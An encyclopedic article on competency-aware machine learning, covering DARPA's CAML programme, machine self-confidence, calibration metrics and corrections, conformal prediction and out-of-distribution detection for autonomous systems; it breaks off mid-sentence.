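# Competency-aware machine learning: autonomous systems that estimate the limits of their own competence

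## What competence means for a learned system, and what DARPA asked for

Competency-aware machine learning is an approach to building learned systems that estimate how well they will perform a task under given conditions and report the estimate to the people who rely on them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) introduced the name in 2019 for a funding programme (CAML), which has since ended. Work on the idea is older than the programme, and much of it comes from robotics.

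A *policy* is the learned rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. For example, a car's developers might train its policy on recordings of daylight drives along dry roads. The policy here is a neural network that receives the camera image as a grid of numbers, then multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a steering angle and a braking force. It can do this with any grid of the right size, so an unlit road in heavy rain yields commands just as a sunny street does, and nothing in the output shows whether a command is sound or a bad guess. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) write that opaque models don't provide a clear estimate of their outputs' accuracy and are often used in situations beyond their training. They test a simulated car with a network that estimates the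 distance to obstacles, and write that darkness may cause the network to miscalculate the distance to an embankment ahead.

In the example, the *training distribution* is the range of scenes in the recordings the policy learned from, and how often each kind occurred. *Distribution shift* is a difference between that distribution and what the car encounters in use. For this car, examples include night, snow, and a camera remounted ten centimetres higher.

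Shift is only one reason why the car may fail. Suppose a pedestrian standing at the kerb in daylight may or may not step out. The recordings contain thousands of nearly identical scenes, but more of the same kind will not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from chance in the world. It is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. On the dark, wet road, the car has a definite stopping distance, but the policy never had the data to learn it. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and it shrinks once the developers record night drives in the rain. The line between the two depends partly on the equipment, since a sharper camera that showed where the pedestrian was looking would let a model learn to predict some of what had seemed like chance. The remedies also differ, since a lower speed leaves room for the pedestrian, while the wet road calls for more data,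 or for a human driver in the meantime.

Many networks attach a probability to each output, but this probability is not an estimate of competence. Developers fit it to the training distribution, so it may not match how often the network is right when the data differ from that distribution. It also applies only to a single output, whereas a passenger in an autonomous vehicle wants to know whether the vehicle can handle the whole trip.

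### Competence as a relation

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competence through several elements that have to be named together, although in ordinary speech it sounds like a property of the system, such as weight or top speed. The paper explains these elements with the example of an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the cargo. The software can estimate the gang's location from sensors along the roads.

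The *agent* is the set of algorithms, models and data that chooses the truck's turns. It excludes the hardware, so the same software on a weaker processor counts as the same agent in a different *context*. The context also includes the road map, the choice of sensors, the starting positions, the weather and the traffic. *Outcomes* are whatever results someone cares about, such as the time to delivery, the number of interceptions, the number of damaged doughnuts or even the truck's courtesy towards other road users. An *evaluator* judges those outcomes against a *standard*, such as a minimum rate of successful deliveries. The evaluator may be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, a city official, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself. Israelsen and colleagues write an indicator of competence as I(· | C, 𝒜, Σ), which compares outcomes with the standards Σ for the agent 𝒜 in the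 context C and can change if any of the three changes.

Whether the truck is competent depends on the standard it has to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gets through in 92 of 100 runs on a certain map. It is competent for a bakery that can accept losing one load in ten. Now suppose a clinic wants the same truck, running the same software, to carry medical supplies over the same roads, and needs it to get through 99 times in 100. Israelsen and colleagues point out that such a change of cargo does not alter the difficulty of the task, so the truck should still get through about 92 times in 100, which means it is not competent for the clinic.

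Nor is a competent policy the same thing as the best available policy. Israelsen and colleagues model the truck's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states (here, the positions of truck and gang), a set of actions (go straight, turn left, turn right, go back, stay), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for every step. In their example the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 on reaching its destination uncaught. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and the optimal policy is the one that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

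V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. On a map where every route runs past the gang, even the policy with the highest V may lose the doughnuts on most runs. A dispatcher would then be right to keep the truck in the depot, although no policy could do better.

A useful statement of competence therefore has to specify the conditions under which it holds. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a broad claim that the software lets the truck navigate city streets safely with heavy loads in hot and humid weather. They contrast it with the narrower claim that, on this road network, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts at no more than 50 km/h, while the sensors operate between 0 and 30 °C. Only the narrower claim is specific enough for a dispatcher to act on and for a test to refute.

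Israelsen and colleagues attribute the limits of competence to *bounded rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for reasoning with finite information and computing power. It applies to both the machine and its designers. Designers build in assumptions about the factors they thought of, such as the gang's usual behaviour, and leave out others, such as the effect of unusual weather on the sensors. When an assumption fails, the chance that the agent performs as designed falls, often drastically. Israelsen and colleagues concede that self-assessment has the same limit, because an agent can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for".

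The assessment also depends on whether it is made before, during or after a run. Beforehand, the dispatcher needs to decide whether to send the truck, and the estimate has to rest on simulation or past experience. During the run, new information may arrive, such as a road closure, and the software can compare what it expected with what is happening. An assessment after the run is too late to help that delivery, but it can show whether the truck needs better software or hardware. An advance estimate is the most useful for planning, but it is also the most vulnerable to changes in conditions during the run.

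### From hand-set confidence to self-assessment

Before CAML, this was usually called machine self-confidence. Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes coined the term in a 2015 paper, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. According to Israelsen and colleagues, they used it for indicators that alert users to gaps in a system's perception and decision-making while it works. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) says their method required experts to assign a confidence value in advance for every scenario the system might encounter. Experts can do that for rain and darkness, but not for scenarios nobody thought of, where a warning would be most useful.

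The next step was to have the system compute the value. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to give people grounds for trusting autonomous systems, credits Aitken with a proposal to report self-confidence as a single number from −1 (no confidence in achieving the mission's objectives) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 meaning total uncertainty. Israelsen, Ahmed and their co-authors developed this work into a framework called FaMSeC, which derives such values from the system's planning calculations.

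### The CAML programme

DARPA announced CAML on 31 January 2019. In the announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), DARPA criticised autonomous systems for giving no real-time feedback when weather or lighting made their competence fluctuate. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, wanted operators to know when to let a machine do its job, when to supervise it and which of several machines to send. Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night.

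StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* reproduces text from DARPA's call for proposals, in which the agency argued that testing before deployment could no longer establish how competent a learning system was. Learning systems and their environments had become so complex that traditional verification and validation, meaning checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose, was "increasingly unrealistic for end users". Operators had to mediate the machine's actions instead, which took up time that autonomy was meant to free.

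DARPA divided the research into three areas. Under *self-knowledge of experiences*, teams were to develop ways for a system to discover and remember the conditions it meets. Designers would name some of these conditions beforehand, and the system would have to find others. Under *self-knowledge of task strategies*, a system would analyse its own behaviour, sort it into recurring patterns and identify what each pattern depends on. The call gives the example of a rule for a self-driving car: "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." The two areas inform each other. If the analysis shows that the car slows down on dirt, then road surface is a condition worth remembering, even if no designer had listed it. Finding such unlisted conditions took CAML beyond the hand-set values of 2015. The third area, *competency-aware learning*, would combine the memory and the strategies into what DARPA called competency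 statements, which describe in terms a person can understand how the system does its task and how well it can be expected to do it. Allen (2021), in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, summarises the scheme as conditions (why), strategies (how) and performance (result). Allen was principal investigator of MindfuL, the CAML project at the defence company BAE Systems.

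A fourth strand, demonstrations on military platforms, was to follow the research. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, teams would first test on systems of their own choosing and finally on government ones. DARPA did not want handcrafted solutions for single applications, and developing new learning platforms was out of scope. CAML would score how accurately a machine described its own competence, not how people perceived it. This made the research easier to measure, but a team could score perfectly without showing that any operator had made a better decision, even though DARPA's stated purpose was to build machines that people could trust as partners.

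DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists four contracts from the autumn of 2019, worth a total of $20.9 million: $4.7 million for SRI International, $6 million for Raytheon BBN Technologies, $5.4 million for Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and $4.9 million for BAE Systems (the amounts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding).

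The research company Charles River Analytics also ran a CAML project, called ALPACA. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) announced a collaboration with that company and the University of Massachusetts Amherst on how robots can model the competence of their own perception in unfamiliar surroundings. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* records a small grant of $135,030 that ran from January 2021 to November 2022.

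An early ALPACA experiment shows what a strategy can look like. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes how the team trained an agent in a simple grid world on both slippery and normal surfaces. The agent learned to keep well away from obstacles on slippery surfaces and to take the shortest path on normal ones. The team was then able to recover these strategies from the agent's observed behaviour alone, because the paths from many trials fell into separate clusters. The team planned to move next to a simulator for drones and cars, and then to an outdoor robot. A grid world with two surfaces is an easy case because the experimenters knew beforehand what they were looking for.

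Less is public about the programme's end than about its beginning. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a March 2023 listing by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, described CAML in the present tense, with Lael Rudd as project lead. DARPA's *CAML*, the agency's programme page, now carries the notice "This program is now complete" but gives no date. Four years from the first contracts would have run to the autumn of 2023. There appears to be no public final report, independent evaluation, or account of the platform demonstrations or of a transition to military use. The closest thing to evidence of follow-on work is a 2022 remark by Planer and Sierchio, who worked on CAML at BAE Systems, that their research was continuing towards the control of drone swarms. Outsiders therefore have to judge the programme by papers from the teams it funded.

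DARPA's stated aim was for a learned system to be able to answer four questions: what has it learned to do, under which conditions did it learn this, what strategy does it use, and how likely is it to succeed now? For the car trained on daylight drives, the developers could piece together answers to the first three from the recordings and the car's behaviour. The fourth requires a forecast of how the car will perform in tonight's rain, which no one can make until someone defines success.

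## How to tell whether a competence estimate is right

A single drive can refute a competence estimate only if the estimate was 0% or 100%. Suppose the car's developers count a drive as a success if the car arrives without anyone having to take the wheel, and the estimate for tonight's drive in the rain is 70%. If the drive succeeds, the estimate could still be wrong, because a car with a true chance of 40% would also succeed on many such nights. If the drive fails, the estimate could still be right, because a car with a 70% chance of success fails on about three such nights in ten.

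The developers can learn more from many drives by collecting every drive that received an estimate of 70% and counting the successes. If 70% is right and the drives are independent, ten drives will bring five or fewer successes about 15% of the time, so a count of five is weak evidence against the estimate. In a hundred drives, fifty or fewer successes would come up less than once in ten thousand such series, so the developers could conclude from such a result that the estimate was too high. Long series are expensive on real robots, so Zollo and Zemel (2025) used a simulator for *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, their study of large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran 500 trials for each set of tasks.

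### Scoring many runs

A competence estimate is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Zollo and Zemel write C for the estimate and Y for the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

In an invented record of ten drives, five are on damp roads and five are in heavy rain. The system estimates a 0.8 probability of success for each drive on damp roads, and four of the five succeed. It estimates 0.4 for each drive in heavy rain, and two of the five succeed. The estimates match the success rates exactly, though ten drives are far too few to establish calibration.

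The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts N runs into bins of similar estimates, takes the gap between success rate and mean estimate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of runs nₘ in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |success rate in bin m − mean estimate in bin m|

Here both gaps are zero. If the estimates had been 0.95 on damp roads and 0.75 in heavy rain, with the same outcomes, the gaps would be 0.15 and 0.35 and the ECE would be 0.25.

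*Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate the runs that succeed from those that fail. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of successes above each possible cut-off against the share of failures above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ten drives contain six successes and four failures, which make 24 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 12 pairs, the failure in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The overconfident estimates of 0.95 and 0.75 also have an AUC of 0.71, because they rank the drives in the same order.

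The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

BS = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

| Estimates for the ten drives | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on damp roads, 0.4 in heavy rain | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 on damp roads, 0.75 in heavy rain | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 on every drive | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 on every drive | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

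Six of the ten drives succeed, so a constant estimate of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. But it doesn't help anyone decide which drives to allow, because it is the same for every drive. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that calibration error permits such trivial solutions. A constant estimate of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25, because its squared difference from the outcome is always 0.5². The overconfident estimates score worse than 0.25, although they contain information about which drives are risky.

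Ovadia and colleagues write the Brier score as uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall success rate, and here it equals 0.24. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and here it equals 0.04. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is zero for the calibrated estimates and 0.0725 for the overconfident ones. The Brier scores are therefore 0.20 for the calibrated estimates and 0.2725 for the overconfident ones, as in the table. Because uncertainty depends on the success rate, a Brier score means little unless that rate is also known. For a car that succeeds on 95% of its drives, a constant estimate of 0.95 scores about 0.05, so a score of 0.10 would be poor.

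Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If the car's estimates were the wrong way round, 0.4 on damp roads and 0.8 in heavy rain, a single wide bin would still give an ECE of zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore treats ECE as a secondary check, behind the Brier score and log loss. Log loss is −log c after a success and −log(1 − c) after a failure. The penalty for a failure grows without limit as c approaches 1, whereas a single run can add at most 1 to the Brier sum.

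The Brier score and ECE can disagree. When Zollo and Zemel averaged a robot's confidence over all the steps of a task so far, instead of using the latest step alone, the Brier score improved but the ECE generally got worse. Averaging gave failed runs lower confidence than successful ones, which helped to tell them apart, but the confidence in failed runs was still far too high. Anyone who looked only at ECE would have rejected the more informative signal.

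### DARPA's two cars

DARPA's announcement of CAML described a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. In those conditions, the first car distinguishes a person from an inanimate object with 90% accuracy and has performed the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has performed the task fewer than 100 times. The rider has to weigh the second car's higher accuracy against the first car's greater experience.

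A confidence interval makes the comparison possible. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The Wilson formula suits records close to perfect because the simpler textbook interval can run past 100%, as it would for the second car. It gives about 88 to 92% for 900 correct judgements out of 1,000, and about 94.5 to 99.8% for 98 out of 99. The intervals do not overlap, so the car with the shorter record is the better choice. But "fewer than 100" could also mean ten. Ten correct judgements out of ten give an interval of 72 to 100%, which overlaps the first car's, so the rider could no longer tell which car was better.

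This assumes that the recorded cases were like tonight's. Suppose 90 of the second car's 99 cases came from well-lit streets, where it was always right, and nine came from unlit roads, where it was right eight times. For a trip on unlit roads, only those nine cases count, and their interval is about 57 to 98%. The first car may then be safer. The interval for 98 out of 99 doesn't reflect this difference between roads, because the formula uses only the number of correct cases and the total. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but 99 pedestrians on a single evening would not be independent cases.

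This accuracy is also not the same as competence at driving. If a trip involved 50 such judgements, errors were independent, and a single error spoiled the trip, 99% accuracy would mean success on only about 61% of trips.

### Correcting the estimates afterwards

When estimates are consistently too high or too low, developers can correct them without retraining the system. They compare its estimates with the outcomes of runs it did not learn from, then fit a function that turns each raw estimate into a better one.

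*Platt scaling* adjusts the *logit*, the raw score z that σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. It replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and chooses a and b to minimise log loss on the held-out runs. In the ten-drive example, a ≈ 0.97 and b ≈ −1.47 turn the overconfident estimates of 0.95 and 0.75 into 0.8 and 0.4.

*Temperature scaling* has one parameter, a temperature T that divides the logit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling with b = 0. A T of 2 turns an estimate of 0.95 into about 0.81 and one of 0.75 into about 0.63. No temperature can turn 0.75 into 0.4, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number keeps a two-outcome estimate above 0.5.

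*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that may rise or stay level but never fall, choosing the steps that give the smallest squared error. On the ten drives it would return the two observed success rates. Because the method assumes no particular curve, it needs enough data to keep the steps from following chance variation in the sample.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular. It found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4 and 10%. One of the worst was a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it only to 5.0%. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found isotonic regression better on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs,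 and temperature scaling more reliable on medical images.

Platt and temperature scaling normally keep the order of the estimates, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties, so none of them can improve discrimination much. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), temperature scaling failed because it cannot create a distinction between right and wrong answers that the original scores lack. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of correction methods, measures both how much calibration error a method removes and how much it damages the original predictions.

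Better discrimination requires new information. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, supplied some with a second model that assesses the first. Their first model, here the success model, estimates a robot's chance of success from checks on whether its designers' assumptions still hold, and predicts success if the chance exceeds 50%. The second, here the checking model, estimates the probability that this prediction is correct. It uses four features:

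- the average distance from the present situation to the most similar ones in the success model's training data
- the probability the success model gives to the outcome it predicts
- the robot's cost so far (such as time spent) as a share of the predicted final cost
- the percentage of the task already completed

Cao and colleagues tested the method on two robots. A simulated robot had to reach its charger in time despite faults such as a noisy camera or altered speed, and a real Sawyer arm had to arrange nine blocks on a table. The checking model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

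| Model | Navigation: AUC | Navigation: ECE | Robot arm: AUC | Robot arm: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Success model with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Checking model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

In navigation, Platt scaling matched the checking model's ECE of 0.7% but left the AUC at 0.911. The checking model had also been trained on extra data, so Cao and colleagues gave the success model the same data. This raised the success model's AUC above the checking model's in navigation but left it below on the robot arm.

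The AUC figures are not directly comparable, however. The success model's AUC measures how well it separates successes from failures, and the checking model's measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore does not mean that the robot became that much better at predicting success. Getting a competence estimate requires combining the two outputs. For example, if the success model predicts failure and the checking model gives a 90% chance that this prediction is correct, the chance of success is 10%. Cao and colleagues left the best way of combining them to future work. The calibration result is easier to interpret, but obtaining it requires more runs and a usable measure of progress through the task.

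### Conformal prediction

The methods so far are meant to produce the right probability. *Conformal prediction* instead starts from an error rate the developers will accept and finds a threshold that keeps errors at or below that rate. For example, if a network predicts the car's stopping distance, the developers might want the real distance to exceed the allowed distance in at most 20% of stops.

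1. They make nine test stops that the network did not learn from and record by how many metres the real distance exceeded the prediction. In order of size, the results are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0.
2. They multiply the number of tests plus one by the success rate they want, rounding up if necessary: 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. They take the eighth-smallest result, 2.6 metres, as the threshold.
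4. For a new stop with a predicted distance of 30 metres, the car allows 32.6 metres.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new stop with the nine old ones, from smallest result to largest. If all ten are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new result is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It exceeds 2.6 metres only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network leads to a large and unhelpful allowance. Roboticists use such thresholds to decide when a robot should stop or ask for help.

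Exchangeability fails if the nine tests took place on dry roads and the new stop is on a wet one, or if the brakes wear down over the months. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that such a shift voids its method's distribution-free guarantee (one that assumes no particular shape for the data). The method was still better calibrated than the model's raw probabilities when the test questions were in different languages from the held-out ones, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.14. Without the guarantee, though, users need fresh tests to know whether a method still works.

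Even when the assumption holds, the 20% is an average over all stops. If one stop in five is on a wet road, the car could exceed its allowance on every wet stop and never on a dry one, and the guarantee would still be met.

### Calibration when conditions change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the data for training, correction and testing came from the same distribution. Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption and distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of strength. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median ECE over all distortions was 0.127 without correction and 0.049 with temperature scaling. In the worst quarter of cases, the ECE was at least 0.180 with temperature scaling and at least 0.110 with an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. On data about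 advertising clicks, temperature scaling made the Brier score slightly worse.

Newer image classifiers behave differently, at least on web photographs. Hekler and colleagues compared three older and three newer designs and found that the newer ones were *under*confident on familiar images. Stronger distortions reduced their calibration error, because they raised the classifiers' confidence relative to their accuracy and so offset some of the underconfidence. Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on familiar images and so removes this benefit. It cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar images, but it raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.034 under the strongest distortions. The fall in calibration error under distortion also seems to depend on pretraining with vast numbers of similar pictures. After the researchers adapted the networks to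 images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error.

Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used natural changes, including new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Starting from large pretrained models and using ensembles both helped. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten familiar images. But this often made calibration worse on familiar images. Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every image, so a value that suits a new scanner may be wrong for the old one.

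The largest failures appear in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, most of them pretrained) on satellite pictures with simulated cloud, noise and blur. On clear images, the average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, while average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could make up for this. A Gaussian process, a model with uncertainty built in, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The encoders' calibration rankings on clear images were almost unrelated to their rankings under cloud. The study used small classifiers on top of fixed encoders, and real clouds may do less damage than simulated ones. But *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction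 to the field, similarly concludes that confidence stops being a stand-in for accuracy once the shift is severe.

Calibration over a whole test set is too weak a requirement for a system that is supposed to know its limits. Suppose a self-driving car estimates an 80% chance of success on each of 100 drives, and 80 succeed, so its estimates are calibrated overall. If 75 of the 80 dry daylight drives succeeded but only 5 of the 20 drives on wet nights, the estimate was too low by about 14 percentage points in daylight and too high by 55 at night. A passenger setting out on a wet night needs an estimate calibrated for wet nights. Checking that requires enough test drives in each combination of conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far more than most developers could test adequately.

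## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and why unfamiliar is not the same as incapable

Developers cannot test a car in every combination of conditions, but they can check whether its current camera images resemble the ones its policy learned from. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A detector gives each input a score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using only familiar data, for example so that 1% of familiar images cause a false alarm.

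To test a detector, researchers mix familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and use the AUC to measure how well the detector's scores separate them. Some unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data only in appearance (*covariate shift*), like a pedestrian in fog. Others contain something for which the system has no right answer (*semantic shift*), like an aeroplane shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog".

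### Four ways to score an input

Output confidence costs the least, because the network computes it anyway. For an input x, a classifier gives each class c a probability p(c | x), and the detector uses the largest:

score(x) = 1 − max p(c | x)

The probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so the classifier may label the aeroplane a cat with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors of this kind also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. They also rejected some familiar photographs, because those with several objects often got low confidence when more than one label was right.

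Other detectors measure distance in *feature space*. Features are the numbers a network computes from the image just before its final answer. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the features e(x) with the average features μ of each class:

score(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts more in directions where familiar images vary little. The method fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The AUC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because telling cats from trucks does not require features that separate cats from dogs.

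A *generative model* estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, and the detector treats improbable inputs as unfamiliar:

score(x) = −log p(x)

A related method uses an *autoencoder*, a network whose encoder f compresses the input x and whose decoder g rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖². This error should be small for familiar inputs, but a powerful autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar ones just as well.

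Probability can be even more misleading. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes an earlier finding that generative models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their own training data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, report an extreme case in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When they filtered out frequencies above 15 Hz, the model almost always assigned higher probability to the filtered recordings than to normal ones (AUC 0.016). The fault lay in the score, since another test on the same model reached an AUC of 0.990. That test converts each recording back into the random noise from which the model would generate it and checks whether the noise has the expected distribution.

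Li and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing two quantities. A generative model estimates p(x), but the probability that x is unfamiliar also depends on how the unfamiliar data are distributed. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar numbers scores each number's unfamiliarity by its distance from 0, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger numbers as more unfamiliar and gets 0.92. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86.

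The last family uses disagreement among the M models of an ensemble. If ŷₘ is the prediction of model m and ȳ is the average prediction, then

score(x) = (1/M) Σ ‖ŷₘ(x) − ȳ(x)‖²

The models should agree where they had plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But more data from familiar conditions can make the models agree about unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues found this with a related method that puts a probability distribution over a network's final weights. As the familiar training data grew, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single model.

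### When the learner is a policy

Most of these tests use separate images, but a policy receives a sequence of observations, and its actions affect what it observes next. A car that steers slightly wrong may drift onto the verge, where its cameras capture views that were not in any recording. Some faults also don't show in any single image. Worn brakes make a car take longer to stop, but the road looks normal, so a detector has to compare the car's actions with their results.

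*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The lander's policy receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four engine commands. It had learned to land by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The detectors learned from 30 normal flights. The researchers then tested them on nine faults, with 20 flights for each. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault started at step 166. The researchers added sensor faults to the recordings afterwards, but introduced engine and movement faults during the flight, so that the policy's reactions affected what followed.

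One detector was an ensemble of *dynamics models*, which predict the next state x from the present state and the action. Each model draws several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest of them:

score at step t = min ‖xₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ₊₁‖²

Another detector calculated statistics, such as averages and trends, over a moving window of recent steps. The table shows which detector had the highest AUC for six of the faults.

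| Fault | Best detector | AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Moving window | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements 2.2 times too large | Dynamics models | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually growing | Dynamics models | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Late sensor readings | Dynamics models | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
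| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Dynamics models | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A mean of 334 steps means the alarm never went off, because only 334 steps remained after the fault began. The dynamics models ranked faulty steps well but raised the alarm late, because their threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. When movements were 2.2 times too large, the moving window had nearly the same AUC as the dynamics models, at 0.899, and raised the alarm after 27 steps on average. Small changes were much harder to detect, and the AUC of the dynamics models fell to 0.61 when movements were only 15% too large.

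Slow changes would seem to suit *CUSUM*, a method from 1954 that adds up small deviations. If eₜ is the deviation at step t, ν its normal average and k an allowance for chance, the running total is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

With ν = 1, k = 0.2 and a steady deviation of 1.5, the CUSUM total grows by 0.3 per step and passes a threshold of 2.9 after ten steps, although no single step looks alarming. But in this benchmark CUSUM had an average AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

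Scores may also rise over time during a normal flight, which can distort such tests. One detector, which measured how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, had an average AUC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. Its average AUC was only 0.54 when they compared the steps after the fault with the same steps of normal flights. All the figures here come from one policy in one simple simulator, so the ranking of detectors may not hold for a robot with cameras. Earlier benchmarks, from 2021 onward, changed physical parameters or corrupted observations in other simulated tasks.

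Other recent detectors use the prediction error of a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next if the system takes a given action. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), an alarm makes the agent discard old experience so that its world model can learn the new dynamics. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) looks for unfamiliar actions instead, for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on familiar data, and its AUC reached 1.0 for the most heavily distorted actions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) averages the gap between predicted and measured values over the next n steps:

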